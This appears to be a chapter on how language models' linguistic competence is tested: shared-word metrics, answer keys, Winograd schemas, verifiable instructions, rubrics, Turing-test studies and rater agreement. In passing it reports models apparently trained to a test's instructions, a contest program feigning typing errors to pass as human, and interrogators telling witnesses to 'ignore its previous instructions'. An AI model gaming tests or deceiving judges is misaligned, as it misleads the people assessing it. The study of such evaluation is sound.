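The likelihood ratio shows how much depends on this. Suppose that two checkers pass the same answer, each passes 90 per cent of good answers and 10 per cent of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. Their ratios multiply to 81, so even odds become a probability of about 99 per cent. But suppose that both share the same half of the candidate's errors, and that their verdicts are otherwise independent. The probability that they both pass a good answer is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and for a bad answer it is

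0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

The ratio is only about 2, and the probability that the answer is good is 66 per cent, compared with 64 per cent after one check. More checkers with the same blind spot could never raise the probability above two thirds, because they would all pass the shared errors as readily as good answers.

Different tests can share the same flaw. Schlangen reproduces a question from a well-known collection, in which a short passage is followed by the question of whether Barq's root beer is a Pepsi product. The passage says that the Coca-Cola Company bottles it, so a reader can work out that the answer is no. A language model may instead remember this from its training. A model with a good memory may do well on ten sets of questions about well-known facts, and the agreement between them will look like evidence that it reads well.

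For this reason psychologists also look for discriminant validity, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske emphasised in 1959 and which requires that a test not agree too closely with tests of something else. The tester could remove the passages and ask the same questions. If the model does just as well, its scores reflect memory more than reading. This works because she suspected that memory was the problem and could think of a way to exclude it. If the same people wrote all ten sets and shared a mistaken idea of what some phrase means, removing the passages would not reveal their mistake.

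## Can the right answers be written down in advance?

A tester who plants errors in a set of letters knows the right verdicts before any checker sees them. In the same way, an examiner can write an answer key for a whole test as she writes the questions. A clerk who doesn't know the language can then use the key to mark the papers. A fluent candidate can't persuade the clerk to give a higher mark, and anyone who doubts the key can read it.

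But "The patient died on Tuesday" has many good rewordings, so the examiner must either find a rule for crediting answers outside her answer key or ask questions that allow only a few responses.

### Counting shared words

The best-known rule for crediting unlisted answers is BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues devised for machine translation. According to *Grammar Accuracy Evaluation (GAE)* (2021), it has been the most used measure in that field since it appeared in 2002. A program compares a translation with a reference answer, which someone wrote in advance, and counts the words and short sequences of words that the two share. For sequences of n words, the precision is

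pₙ = (n-word sequences in the response that match the reference) / (all n-word sequences in the response)

A sequence counts as a match at most as many times as it appears in the reference. Without this cap, a response that only repeated the word "the" would have perfect single-word precision against any reference containing "the".

*A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) gives the full formula. With equal weights it is

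BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × ... × p_N)^(1/N)

where N is the length of the longest sequence counted, usually four. BP is a penalty for brevity. It equals 1 if the response is longer than the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the response. It stops a system from scoring well by translating only the words it is sure of.

Suppose the reference is "The patient died on Tuesday" and the longest sequence is a pair of words. The penalty is 1 for each of these responses, since none is shorter than the reference.

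| Response | Words matched | Word pairs matched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient passed away on Tuesday | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 0.52 |
| The patient kicked the bucket on Tuesday | 4 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 0.44 |
| The patient dined on Tuesday | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 0.63 |

The score for "passed away", for example, is the square root of 4/6 × 2/5. The false sentence scores highest because it differs from the reference by a single word. "Kicked the bucket" scores lowest only because it has the most words that don't match, not because of its tone. "The patient croaked on Tuesday" would score 0.63, the same as the sentence about dinner.

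Adding a second reference has limited benefit, because each new reference raises the scores of similarly spelled sentences, including some that mean something else. Adding "The patient passed away on Tuesday" to the key gives that wording full marks, but it also raises "The patient passed out on Tuesday" from 0.52 to 0.71. "We lost the patient on Tuesday", which is true and fairly gentle, stays at 0.52.

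BLEU was designed to compare systems over a whole collection of sentences, and it should not be relied on for a single sentence of five words. Over thousands of sentences, a system that translates well will usually share more words with the references than one that translates badly. BLEU is therefore a rough indicator of quality, but sharing words with a reference does not in itself make a translation good.

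### Correct answers that are missing from the key

An answer key can miss acceptable answers even to short factual questions, which ought to suit a key better than translation does. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, studied programs' answers to SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. They took answers that did not exactly match the key and asked people to compare each with a reference answer. The raters judged 55 per cent of these pairs equivalent.

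Some of the rejected answers differed trivially from the key, such as "Napoleon" instead of "Napoleon's". Recognizing others as correct took a little knowledge, such as that a sea level rise of "0.5–1.4 m" is the same as "50–140 cm", though the two strings have no word in common. Judging one answer depended on the question, since "secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers" when the question is what type of teacher is retiring most. Judging another depended on the article, which quoted the inventor Nikola Tesla's prediction that "Queen Bees", by which he meant women, would run the world.

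A common remedy is to give partial credit for shared words, but this creates other errors. One program, asked what besides sunshine is typical of the weather in Southern California, answered "rain". The answer key listed "infrequent rain", so the program earned 0.67 out of 1 even though its answer meant nearly the opposite.

Luke, the best of three programs by exact matching, scored 89.8 per cent on that measure and 96.8 per cent when raters judged its answers. More than two thirds of the answers that exact matching marked wrong were therefore right. The weakest program, BiDAF, scored 71.6 and 83.3 per cent, so about two fifths of its answers marked wrong were right. Exact matching also exaggerated the difference between the two best programs, putting Luke more than a percentage point ahead of XLNet, while the raters found them practically equal.

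An answer key that is good enough for testing poor candidates can be nearly useless for telling good ones apart, because good candidates give fewer incorrect answers and so a larger share of the key's rejections are mistakes. Suppose a key rejects 5 per cent of correct answers and every incorrect one. If a candidate is right 60 per cent of the time, the key rejects 3 correct answers and 40 incorrect ones in every hundred, so about 7 per cent of its rejections are mistakes. If the candidate is right 98 per cent of the time, the key rejects about 5 correct answers and 2 incorrect ones, so about 71 per cent of its rejections are mistakes.

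Exact matching underrates programs that write their own answers more than it does programs that copy words from an article. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) had people check a sample of answers that exact matching had scored. The measured accuracy of InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model that tended to reply in full sentences, rose by nearly 60 percentage points.

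Bulian and colleagues also proposed a definition of an acceptable unlisted answer. The answer must contain at least the relevant information in the reference, without adding anything misleading or excessively superfluous. It may improve on the reference, so the relation is not symmetric. Two raters judging the same pair agreed 92 per cent of the time, so the definition is clear enough to use. But deciding what is relevant, misleading or superfluous requires understanding the question, and it also depends on the occasion. For example, if the question is when the last Olympics took place, "four months ago" is equivalent to "February 2022" only if someone says it in June 2022.

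### Translation measures in 2025 and 2026

One response to these failures is to keep the reference but compare meanings, or something close to them, instead of spellings. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word and its surroundings into a list of numbers, and counts two words as similar if their lists are similar. COMET22 is a program trained to predict the ratings people had given to earlier translations.

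The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares such measures with human ratings every year. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives results for 14 language pairs that had references. *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report on translation models from the Chinese company Tencent, reproduces the organisers' 2026 results for eight pairs.

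The table's system columns show how well a measure agrees with people about which of two translation systems is better and how certain that is. The passage columns show how well it agrees with them about individual translations. The languages and the passage formula changed between years, so only figures in the same column can be safely compared.

| Measure | Basis | Systems, 2025 | Passages, 2025 | Systems, 2026 | Passages, 2026 |
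|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | shared strings of characters | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | BLEU on pieces of words | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| BERTScore | similarity of words in context | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET22 | past human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| Language model as judge | no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |

The judge was GPT-4.1 in 2025 and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026.

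chrF only counts shared characters, yet in both years its scores for systems agreed with human judgments more closely than those of COMET22, which was trained on human ratings. Lavie and colleagues had not expected this, because learned measures had done better in earlier years. They noted that the 2025 passages were longer and deliberately difficult, but did not settle why chrF did better.

Part of the reason may be that developers now tune translation systems to score well on learned measures, which can make those measures worse at predicting quality. When the organisers left out these systems, the figure for COMET22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's hardly changed.

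The success of chrF is also relative. In 2025 the organisers included a control that used only the translation, without the original or the reference, so it could not check accuracy. On passages it scored 0.494, not far below chrF's 0.554. Counting the characters a passage shared with a reference therefore added only a little to what a program could predict from the translation alone.

By 2026 the best measures were language models that were given no reference translation. These models judge a translation as they mark it, rather than against an answer written in advance, which raises the question of whether one model is fit to check another. In 2025 professional translators wrote the references from scratch, but WMT (2026) announced that the next year's would come from correcting machine translations or from "synthetic generation and selection". Someone who corrects a machine's draft will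 probably keep most of its wording, so a system that translates in the same way will match the reference more closely, including any errors that the corrector missed.

### Questions with only a few possible answers

An examiner can avoid unlisted answers by giving the candidate a list to choose from. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, gave a program 80 synonym questions from the TOEFL, an English exam for foreign students. One question asked which of "imposed", "believed", "requested" and "correlated" is closest in meaning to "levied". The program used only statistics about which words occurred in which passages of an encyclopedia. It scored 64.4 per cent, almost exactly the average for applicants to American colleges who came from non-English-speaking countries.

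The question writer had to know what the words meant, even though a marker need not. But she did not have to decide whether "levied" and "imposed" are strictly synonymous, which is doubtful because a government can impose a curfew but hardly levy one. The answer key only requires "imposed" to be clearly better than the other three options. A comparison with poor alternatives is much easier to defend than a claim that two words mean the same thing, so even someone who shared Quine's doubts about synonymy could accept the key.

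Such a test covers only the cases its writer thought clear, and the writer can still be wrong about those. MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, was for years a standard test of language models. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts check a sample of the questions and estimated that about 6.5 per cent of MMLU's questions contained errors, such as a wrong answer in the key or the lack of a single right answer.

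Minimal pairs go further and require no answer from the candidate. A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one respect, one of them acceptable and the other not:

- The letters on the desk are old.
- The letters on the desk is old.

A language model assigns a probability to any sequence of words. It passes if it gives the acceptable sentence in a pair a higher probability than the unacceptable one. *BLiMP* (Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) contains 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs. A program generated them from templates that linguists had written. The two sentences in each pair are so alike that differences in length or subject matter are unlikely to explain the result.

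This works well for grammar, where linguists can often state the rule that a pair illustrates, but it is harder to adapt to appropriateness. "We are sorry to tell you that your husband passed away" and the same sentence with "kicked the bucket" would make a good pair, because nobody would dispute the label. If the second sentence used "died" instead, the label would depend on the particular widow. A model's preference would also be hard to interpret, since a phrase can be improbable just because it is rare.

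The most ambitious tests of this kind were Winograd schemas, which take their name from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. The logician and computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed them in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. The standard example is:

The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," the candidate has to say whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer. Any English speaker finds this easy, but the grammar doesn't determine the answer, so Levesque thought a program would need to know something about trophies and suitcases.

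A schema has only two possible answers, and no one disputes which is correct. The only difficulty is writing the schemas. Levesque rejected "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", which was paired with a version that replaces "pregnant" with "carcinogenic", because a program could get both right just by knowing that pills are never pregnant. He was also wary of a sentence in which a racing car zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since racing cars and speed appear together in countless texts. He wanted schemas that a program could not solve by searching a large collection of text for words that occur together. To meet this condition, the writer of a schema has to imagine every shortcut to the answer, including ones no program has used yet.

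At a competition in 2016, the best program got 58 per cent of a set of related pronoun questions right, where guessing would have scored a little under half. Three years later, a language model called RoBERTa scored about 90 per cent on the standard collection of 273 schemas, after training on a much larger set of similar problems. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, who included some of the test's original proposers, called their later review *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, but they did not conclude that programs had acquired common sense. The answers set in advance were all correct, but producing them was not the evidence of common sense it had been expected to be.

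A tester can expose some shortcuts by withholding information, as when she removes the passage about root beer. Schlangen notes that programs did well on the first large set of questions about photographs without seeing the photographs, because the wording of the questions gave many answers away. Other researchers then built a more balanced set. But no check of this kind removes a more basic limit, that choosing between two sentences is a different skill from producing one. A ward clerk who always picks the better of two condolence letters may still be unable to write either.

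### Instructions that a program can verify

A test can let candidates write freely and still leave the marker nothing to judge if it scores only features that a program can measure. IFEval (Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a test from Google researchers, has about 500 requests containing 25 kinds of instruction, such as writing more than 400 words, using a given keyword at least three times, avoiding commas, and keeping everything in lower case. A short program for each kind checks whether the response follows the instruction.

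Even IFEval required some decisions about ordinary speech. A chatbot told to end its letter with a certain phrase may do so and then add "Let me know if you'd like any changes." On a strict reading, it has failed. IFEval therefore also reports a looser result, for which the program tries removing the first line, the last line and any marks for bold type. On the strict reading, GPT-4 followed every instruction in about 77 per cent of the requests.

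By 2025 many models scored above 80 per cent on IFEval, and Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had trained them on its 25 kinds of instruction. Their successor test, IFBench, has 58 new kinds, such as including a certain number of palindromes. Several leading models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50 per cent on it. The new instructions may also be harder, but the size of the fall suggests that many models had learned IFEval's particular instructions more than the general skill of following instructions. GPT-5, released shortly afterwards, scored a little over 70 per cent on IFBench in tests by the company Artificial Analysis, so IFBench may not stay useful for much longer than IFEval did.

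These success conditions are independent, context-free and machine-checkable, so they avoid circularity, but they leave out almost everything that makes a response good. Suppose someone asks for a letter of condolence of at least 50 words with no commas. A response that repeats "sorry" 50 times meets both conditions but fails as a letter. Training a system on these programs' results doesn't reward it for fulfilling the rest of the request. Pyatkin and colleagues found signs of this problem, since training on verifiable instructions could lead a model to prioritize them over the task they were attached to.

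Recent results from translation suggest how much a test of this kind can miss. Text for computer games contains placeholders where the game will insert a player's name or a number. A translation has to reproduce them exactly, and a program can check whether it does. In a human evaluation that Zheng and colleagues report, Tencent's largest model got a placeholder wrong in 0.08 per cent of samples. On 5,000 samples of text from other everyday uses, their automatic judges found at least one mistranslation in 31.8 per cent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the texts and the checkers differ. Still, someone who checked only the placeholders would have thought the model made almost no mistakes.

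The same report uses a test of 7,344 translation requests with instructions attached, some about code and layout and others about style. Its designers score it with both fixed rules and a language model, which seems unavoidable because a rule can check that a tag has survived but not that a translation sounds conversational.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of things a good response should do and a bad one might do, with points for each. The examiner still writes it in advance, but it describes answers instead of listing them, so an answer can earn credit even if she never thought of its wording.

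HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025, is a large example. It contains 5,000 conversations about health between a user and a chatbot. For each conversation doctors wrote a separate rubric, and 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries took part. The rubrics contain 48,562 different items, worth between −10 and 10 points each. A response's score is

score = (points for the items it meets) / (total of all the positive points)

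and OpenAI uses a language model to decide which items a response meets. At publication its o3 model had the highest average, 60 per cent.

A rubric for the letter to the widow might look like this:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that the patient died on Tuesday | 5 |
| Gives the ward's telephone number | 3 |
| Expresses sympathy without sounding like a form | 4 |
| Uses a flippant expression | −6 |

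A letter might give the number, say that her husband "kicked the bucket" on Tuesday, and offer no sympathy. It would score (5 + 3 − 6) / 12, or 17 per cent. That seems about right, and this way of scoring is much better than counting shared words.

Applying the items takes very different abilities. A program can look for the telephone number. To see that "passed away" satisfies the first item, a checker needs to understand both phrases only well enough to tell that one implies the other. The items about sympathy and flippancy still require a sense of what is appropriate. HealthBench has items of all these kinds, including whether a response states a particular fact, communicates well, or suits the user's level of knowledge.

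Breaking a verdict into items is still useful. People who disagree about whether a letter is good may agree that it omits the telephone number, and when they disagree about an item, they can see what the dispute is about. Because the doctors wrote a rubric for each conversation, they could also consider what the user had said. If the widow had mentioned that she was a nurse who disliked euphemisms, her rubric could include an item about plain language.

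The points are harder to justify. Nothing about letters of condolence makes one flippant phrase exactly twice as bad as a missing telephone number. The same problem arises in MQM, a scheme in which annotators mark errors in translations. As Lavie and colleagues describe it, a translation generally loses one point for each minor error and five for each major one. Annotators still have to judge which errors are major, and someone had to decide that a major error is as bad as five minor ones. Zheng and colleagues use VISTA-Bench, a test of translating text in images, in which items are worth three, two or one points according to their importance. A checker marks each item as fully met or not met. This makes the marking more uniform, but a half-right translation of a street sign has to count as wholly right or wholly wrong on that item.

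A rubric's author also has to foresee how a response can go wrong. A letter could meet all the positive items above and still mention that the ward urgently needed the bed. The author could add an item against mentioning this, but it would catch only that one mistake. A general item against saying anything hurtful would leave the whole judgement to the checker.

### A comparison with computer code

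These difficulties also arise where success seems far more definite than it does in language, so the vagueness of language can't fully explain them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real faults in computer programs for a model to repair. A repair succeeds if the program then passes tests that programmers wrote before the model saw the problem, so no one has to judge the repair. Experienced programmers screened the problems in 2024 to remove unfair ones.

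In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, which it had picked because models often failed them. OpenAI found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct repairs. That is 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the full set even if all the others are sound. For instance, a test may refer to part of the program by a name that the original programmer chose and the description of the fault never mentions. A model that repairs the fault correctly but uses another name then fails.

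The programmer who wrote such a test made much the same mistake as an examiner who accepts "died" but forgets "passed away". Each had one good answer in mind and wrote a condition that fitted it too closely. The audit's figure is high partly because OpenAI chose problems that capable models kept failing, and faulty tests are more common among those. However, a programmer can check a suspect test by running the repaired program to see whether the fault is gone, while an examiner who doubts her answer key has to ask someone what the words mean.

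## Can agreement among people supply the standard?

An examiner who asks other speakers what a phrase means usually treats their answers as evidence and allows that they could all be mistaken. A bolder proposal is that a usage is correct because suitable speakers accept it, so they could not all be mistaken. On this view, "passed away" fits most letters of condolence because people who write and receive such letters find that it fits.

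If which phrase fits depends on how suitable speakers would respond, a tester can find the standard by counting their verdicts, without judging any phrase herself. She can also answer someone who doubts that there is any fact about which phrase fits, by pointing to how those speakers would respond. But she has to decide which speakers are suitable and what to conclude when they disagree.

### Properties that depend on a response

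Philosophers call a property response-dependent if a thing has it because suitable observers would respond to it in a certain way. The usual example is colour, on the view that red things are those that look red to normal people in normal conditions. This differs from taking a vote, because only the responses of suitable observers count. If a flash of light left everyone colour-blind tomorrow, tomatoes would no longer look red to anyone, but most of us would say that the tomatoes were still red and that people had stopped being normal observers.

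The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks Alan Turing held a view of this kind about intelligence. In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to seem human, and then says which is which. Proudfoot argues in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications* (2020) that the usual reading of Turing, on which anything that behaves intelligently enough is intelligent, fails to explain the game's design. If Turing had only wanted to examine the machine's behaviour, he could have set it some tasks, without a second contestant or deception.

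Proudfoot's later paper, *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), cites a 1948 report in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. On Proudfoot's reading of Turing, a computer is intelligent if it seems so to an average interrogator who plays the game with it.

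The conversation must be unrestricted, meaning it can be about almost anything, whereas Turing's 1948 version was confined to chess. An average interrogator is one with no expertise about machines. Proudfoot also limits the criterion to the actual world, which excludes an imaginary machine that stores a reply to every possible conversation. Success in the game is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, because Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail.

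Some scholars think Turing meant the opposite by "emotional" and was warning against prejudice. On either reading, the criterion shows how a standard can depend on people's responses without being a matter of public opinion. Turing thought it absurd to settle by Gallup poll whether machines can think. His game hides the machine, so that its looks don't count against it, and makes the interrogator compare it directly with a person. These conditions help the interrogator judge well, as daylight helps people judge colour.

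Sugawara and Tsugita start from almost the same criterion, which they call Formulation 2.1, but replace "is intelligent" with "understands language". They find the result unsatisfactory for three reasons that other critics had raised about Turing's game. When a machine wins, we can't tell whether it did well or the interrogator asked poor questions. The game also rewards a machine for hiding its abilities. In the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the game, one winning program made typing errors on purpose and then corrected them at human speed. Finally, people can fail the test, as when judges in the same contest took a person for a machine because of their long, well-written paragraphs full of information.

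Their Formulation 4.1, the definition discussed earlier with "understands language" on both sides, replaces the game with a test. The criterion is whether the results convince an average observer that the system understands language under the conditions tested. An investigator can apply this definition despite its circularity, as with the account of red.

The circularity is a bigger problem for the observers. Someone can see a tomato as red without any opinion about what redness is, but an observer who estimates the probability that a program understands short stories needs some idea of what understanding them involves. If her only idea is Formulation 4.1, she has to estimate whether average observers would be convinced, and they have to estimate the same thing about one another, so a rumour could settle the matter. Sugawara and Tsugita make the circularity harmless by letting a test's users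 define understanding for themselves. But the standard then comes from the users' definition, and the observers' agreement is only evidence that the system meets it.

### The Turing test as a check by ordinary judges

Turing's game is the best-known attempt to use ordinary people as checkers without giving them a rule. The tester only counts their choices. Jones and Bergen (2026; main results first released in 2025) report the fullest recent version in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and a program on a split screen.

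The researchers told the models that they were about to take a Turing test and should convince the interrogator they were human, and gave them some background about the study. They also gave some models the persona of a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the interrogator chose each program as the human. There were 1,023 rounds in all.

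| Program | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

A program usually counts as passing if interrogators do no better than chance at picking out the person. Both models passed with the persona. GPT-4.5's result is odd, though, if the aim was to be indistinguishable from a person. Interrogators who could not tell the two apart would have chosen it as the person about half the time. They chose it nearly three times in four, so they were responding to a real difference between the witnesses but drawing the wrong conclusion from it, and reversing their verdicts would have identified the person at that same rate.

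The reasons interrogators gave help to explain this. They most often cited linguistic style, such as a typing error (27 per cent of reasons), and the way the conversation flowed (23 per cent). They cited knowledge and reasoning much less often. They made small talk in 61 per cent of rounds and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this, and those who did may simply have been better at the game.

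The results are hard to accept as a measure of linguistic competence. GPT-4o, which can write a competent letter in dozens of languages, did no better than ELIZA, which mostly turns the user's sentences into questions. GPT-4.5 scored twice as high with a persona, although its command of English presumably stayed the same. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of the study, Bergen says that the test is increasingly measuring humanlikeness. That seems right, and being humanlike is neither necessary nor sufficient for using language well. For example, a lack of typing errors doesn't make a letter of condolence worse, even if it makes the letter seem less human.

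Because five minutes is a short time, Jones and Bergen ran a further study in which 205 people from Prolific played 396 rounds of 15 minutes each. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. They report that even with the extra time, three systems, evidently including GPT-5, won at least half their rounds when suitably prompted.

People do a little better in simpler games. *Who are you?* (2026) describes one in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a single partner, who was either a person or a model. They identified the partner correctly 68 per cent of the time overall, and 60 per cent when it was a model. The same review cites an earlier study in which real people passed as human in only 66 per cent of their games. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 models talked in groups where everyone was both judge and respondent,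 and people still sometimes mistook models for humans.

Judges might do better in a language that models have been trained on less. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected this of Finnish, partly because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. They had 36 people question another participant and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, for as long as they liked. The researchers asked the model itself to write the persona instructions that would make it a credible imitator. Bergen had suggested that models can appear human without being able to work out what that takes, but this model apparently could work it out.

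Contrary to the prediction, 17 judges were right in their final answers, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few judges, the result is also compatible with judges being right about two thirds of the time, so it would be rash to call the model indistinguishable from a Finn. The model also had an advantage because it had access to the length of the human's answer.

The judges' reasons are more informative than the score. Sixteen judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author in 23 verdicts, of which 2 were right, 15 wrong and 6 undecided. One judge, who had asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves, chose an answer with a colloquial verb form and a missing comma over one that recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. In earlier games between people, where an outsider pretended to belong to a community, linguistic cues had been the most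 reliable. But here the model had generated instructions for itself to write casually and leave some sentences incomplete, while many people write more carefully when a researcher is watching. So the judges presumably recognized colloquial Finnish correctly but were mistaken about who would write it.

A tester who wants to know whether a reply is appropriate could avoid much of this by asking the judges that question without mentioning the author.

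### What a typical reader would infer

Researchers who build language tests have taken this more direct route. In 2005 Dagan, Glickman and Magnini organised a competition called Recognising Textual Entailment, in which programs decided whether one short text followed from another. In logic, the second text follows only if it can't be false while the first is true. The organisers used a looser condition, under which the second follows if a person who read the first would typically infer that the second was most likely true. This success condition is response-dependent, and a checker can apply it without a theory of meaning.

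The linguists Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) objected, in *Local Textual Inference: Can It Be Defined or Circumscribed?*, that it runs together inferences of different kinds. Suppose a text says that the nurse managed to telephone the widow and that some of the husband's colleagues came to the funeral. A reader may infer that:

- the nurse telephoned the widow, which must be true if the text is;
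- telephoning her took some effort, which the word "managed" conveys;
- not all the colleagues came, which the writer could take back by adding "in fact, they all did";
- the husband had been in hospital, which is a guess from what we know about nurses.

Zaenen and colleagues argued that inferences that depend on language fall into three well-defined varieties, like the first three in this list, and that general knowledge forms a fourth, vaguer one. They found examples in the competition that fitted none of these varieties, and proposed adding examples that did. Their complaint matters for testing linguistic competence because a program that misses the point about the hospital may know little about hospitals, while one that misses that the nurse telephoned has failed to understand "managed".

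Christopher Manning (2006) answered in a paper whose title says that local textual inference is hard to circumscribe, "but you know it when you see it". He argued that ordinary people recognise these inferences without training in semantics and mostly agree about them. He also thought that a program that answers questions from documents needs to draw the conclusions a sensible reader would, whatever a linguist would call them. Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen protested in reply that they wanted to distinguish the kinds of inference, not to leave any out.

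Manning seems right about what such programs are for, and his opponents seem right about what a wrong answer shows. But sorting the inferences still requires competent speakers to notice that "some" can be followed by "in fact, all" and that "managed to telephone" can't be followed by "but didn't telephone". The linguists' scheme requires narrower judgements, on which people are less likely to differ.

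How far people agree about the broader ones depends partly on how the organisers chose the examples. Two annotators judged each pair of texts and agreed about 80 per cent of the time. The organisers discarded the pairs on which they disagreed, then removed a further 13 per cent of the original collection because it looked controversial. The programs were therefore never tested on about a third of the pairs. A typical reader's inference is a usable standard for the remaining pairs because the organisers had removed most of the pairs on which readers may have no typical inference.

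### Agreement beyond chance

Eighty per cent sounds high, but two people who ticked boxes without reading would also agree on some items. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure, kappa, that allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of items on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own overall approval rate but ignored the items. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts.

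Suppose two people read 100 letters of condolence. Each approves 80 of them, and they give the same verdict on 80. By chance they would both approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, so they would agree on 68 per cent. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, so they achieved only three eighths of the possible agreement beyond chance.

The same 80 per cent agreement is more impressive when approval is less common, and a lower figure can be even more impressive if there are more categories to choose from. Segersven and Henttonen each sorted the 178 verdicts in their study into five types by what the judge had relied on.

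| Raters | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each approves 80% of letters | 80% | 68% | 0.375 |
| Each approves 50% of letters | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Segersven and Henttonen, five types | 61% | about 28% | 0.46 |

The organisers of the entailment competition also reported a kappa of about 0.6. In an extreme case, if two people each approved 95 letters out of 100 and rejected a different five, they would agree on 90 per cent of the letters, but kappa would be slightly below zero because they never rejected the same one.

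This correction can be harsh when nearly all the letters really are good. Two careful readers will approve nearly all of them, and a couple of disagreements will lower kappa sharply. A more important problem for the proposal that agreement sets the standard is that kappa measures only how closely the raters match each other. Two people who follow the same bad manual exactly will have a kappa of 1. Raters also can't use a low kappa to settle the disputed items. Segersven and Henttonen discussed the 69 verdicts they had sorted differently and adopted one author's choice in 28 cases and the other's in 41, so their final list looks as definite as if they had agreed from the start.

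### Two kinds of disagreement

Some disagreement among people is not noise that a tester can average out by asking more of them. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, collected about 50 judgements on each of roughly 500 pairs of sentences, asking people to mark on a sliding scale how likely one sentence was, given the other. If people had been making small errors around a single right answer, their marks should have formed one cluster. For about a fifth of the pairs, two or more clusters described the marks better, so an average may lie between the clusters, at a point that hardly anybody chose. The disagreements persisted when the researchers collected more ratings and when they varied how much of the surrounding text people saw.

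*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines another source of disagreement. Many rating instructions can reasonably be read in more than one way, so a single rater may regard several ratings of the same item as correct. Most studies still make each rater pick one. The researchers recommend asking instead for a response set, which includes every rating the person would accept as reasonable.

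Two raters who hold the same opinions can still disagree when they have to choose a single verdict. For example, both might regard 60 of 100 letters as clearly fitting, 20 as clearly unfitting and 20 as reasonably either. If they pick at random for those last 20, they will disagree on about ten letters and have a kappa of about 0.76, even though their response sets would match perfectly. Raters with different opinions can also give the same verdict, as when one thinks "fitting" is the only defensible answer and the other thinks either would do but happens to write "fitting".

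If everyone accepts both "died" and "passed away" in a certain letter, there is one standard, and it allows both. If half the speakers insist on "died" and the other half reject it, there may be two standards. A survey that makes each person choose one wording could show an even split in both cases. To distinguish the cases, a tester can ask people to mark every wording they accept, or ask them the same question again a month later. People who accept either wording will often change their answers, while people who accept only one will mostly repeat them.

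### Choosing the judges

Using agreement among suitable speakers as the standard is circular if "suitable" means giving the right answers. The tester needs some other criterion, such as having grown up with the language. But that criterion includes people who read carelessly and people who have never had to write a condolence letter.

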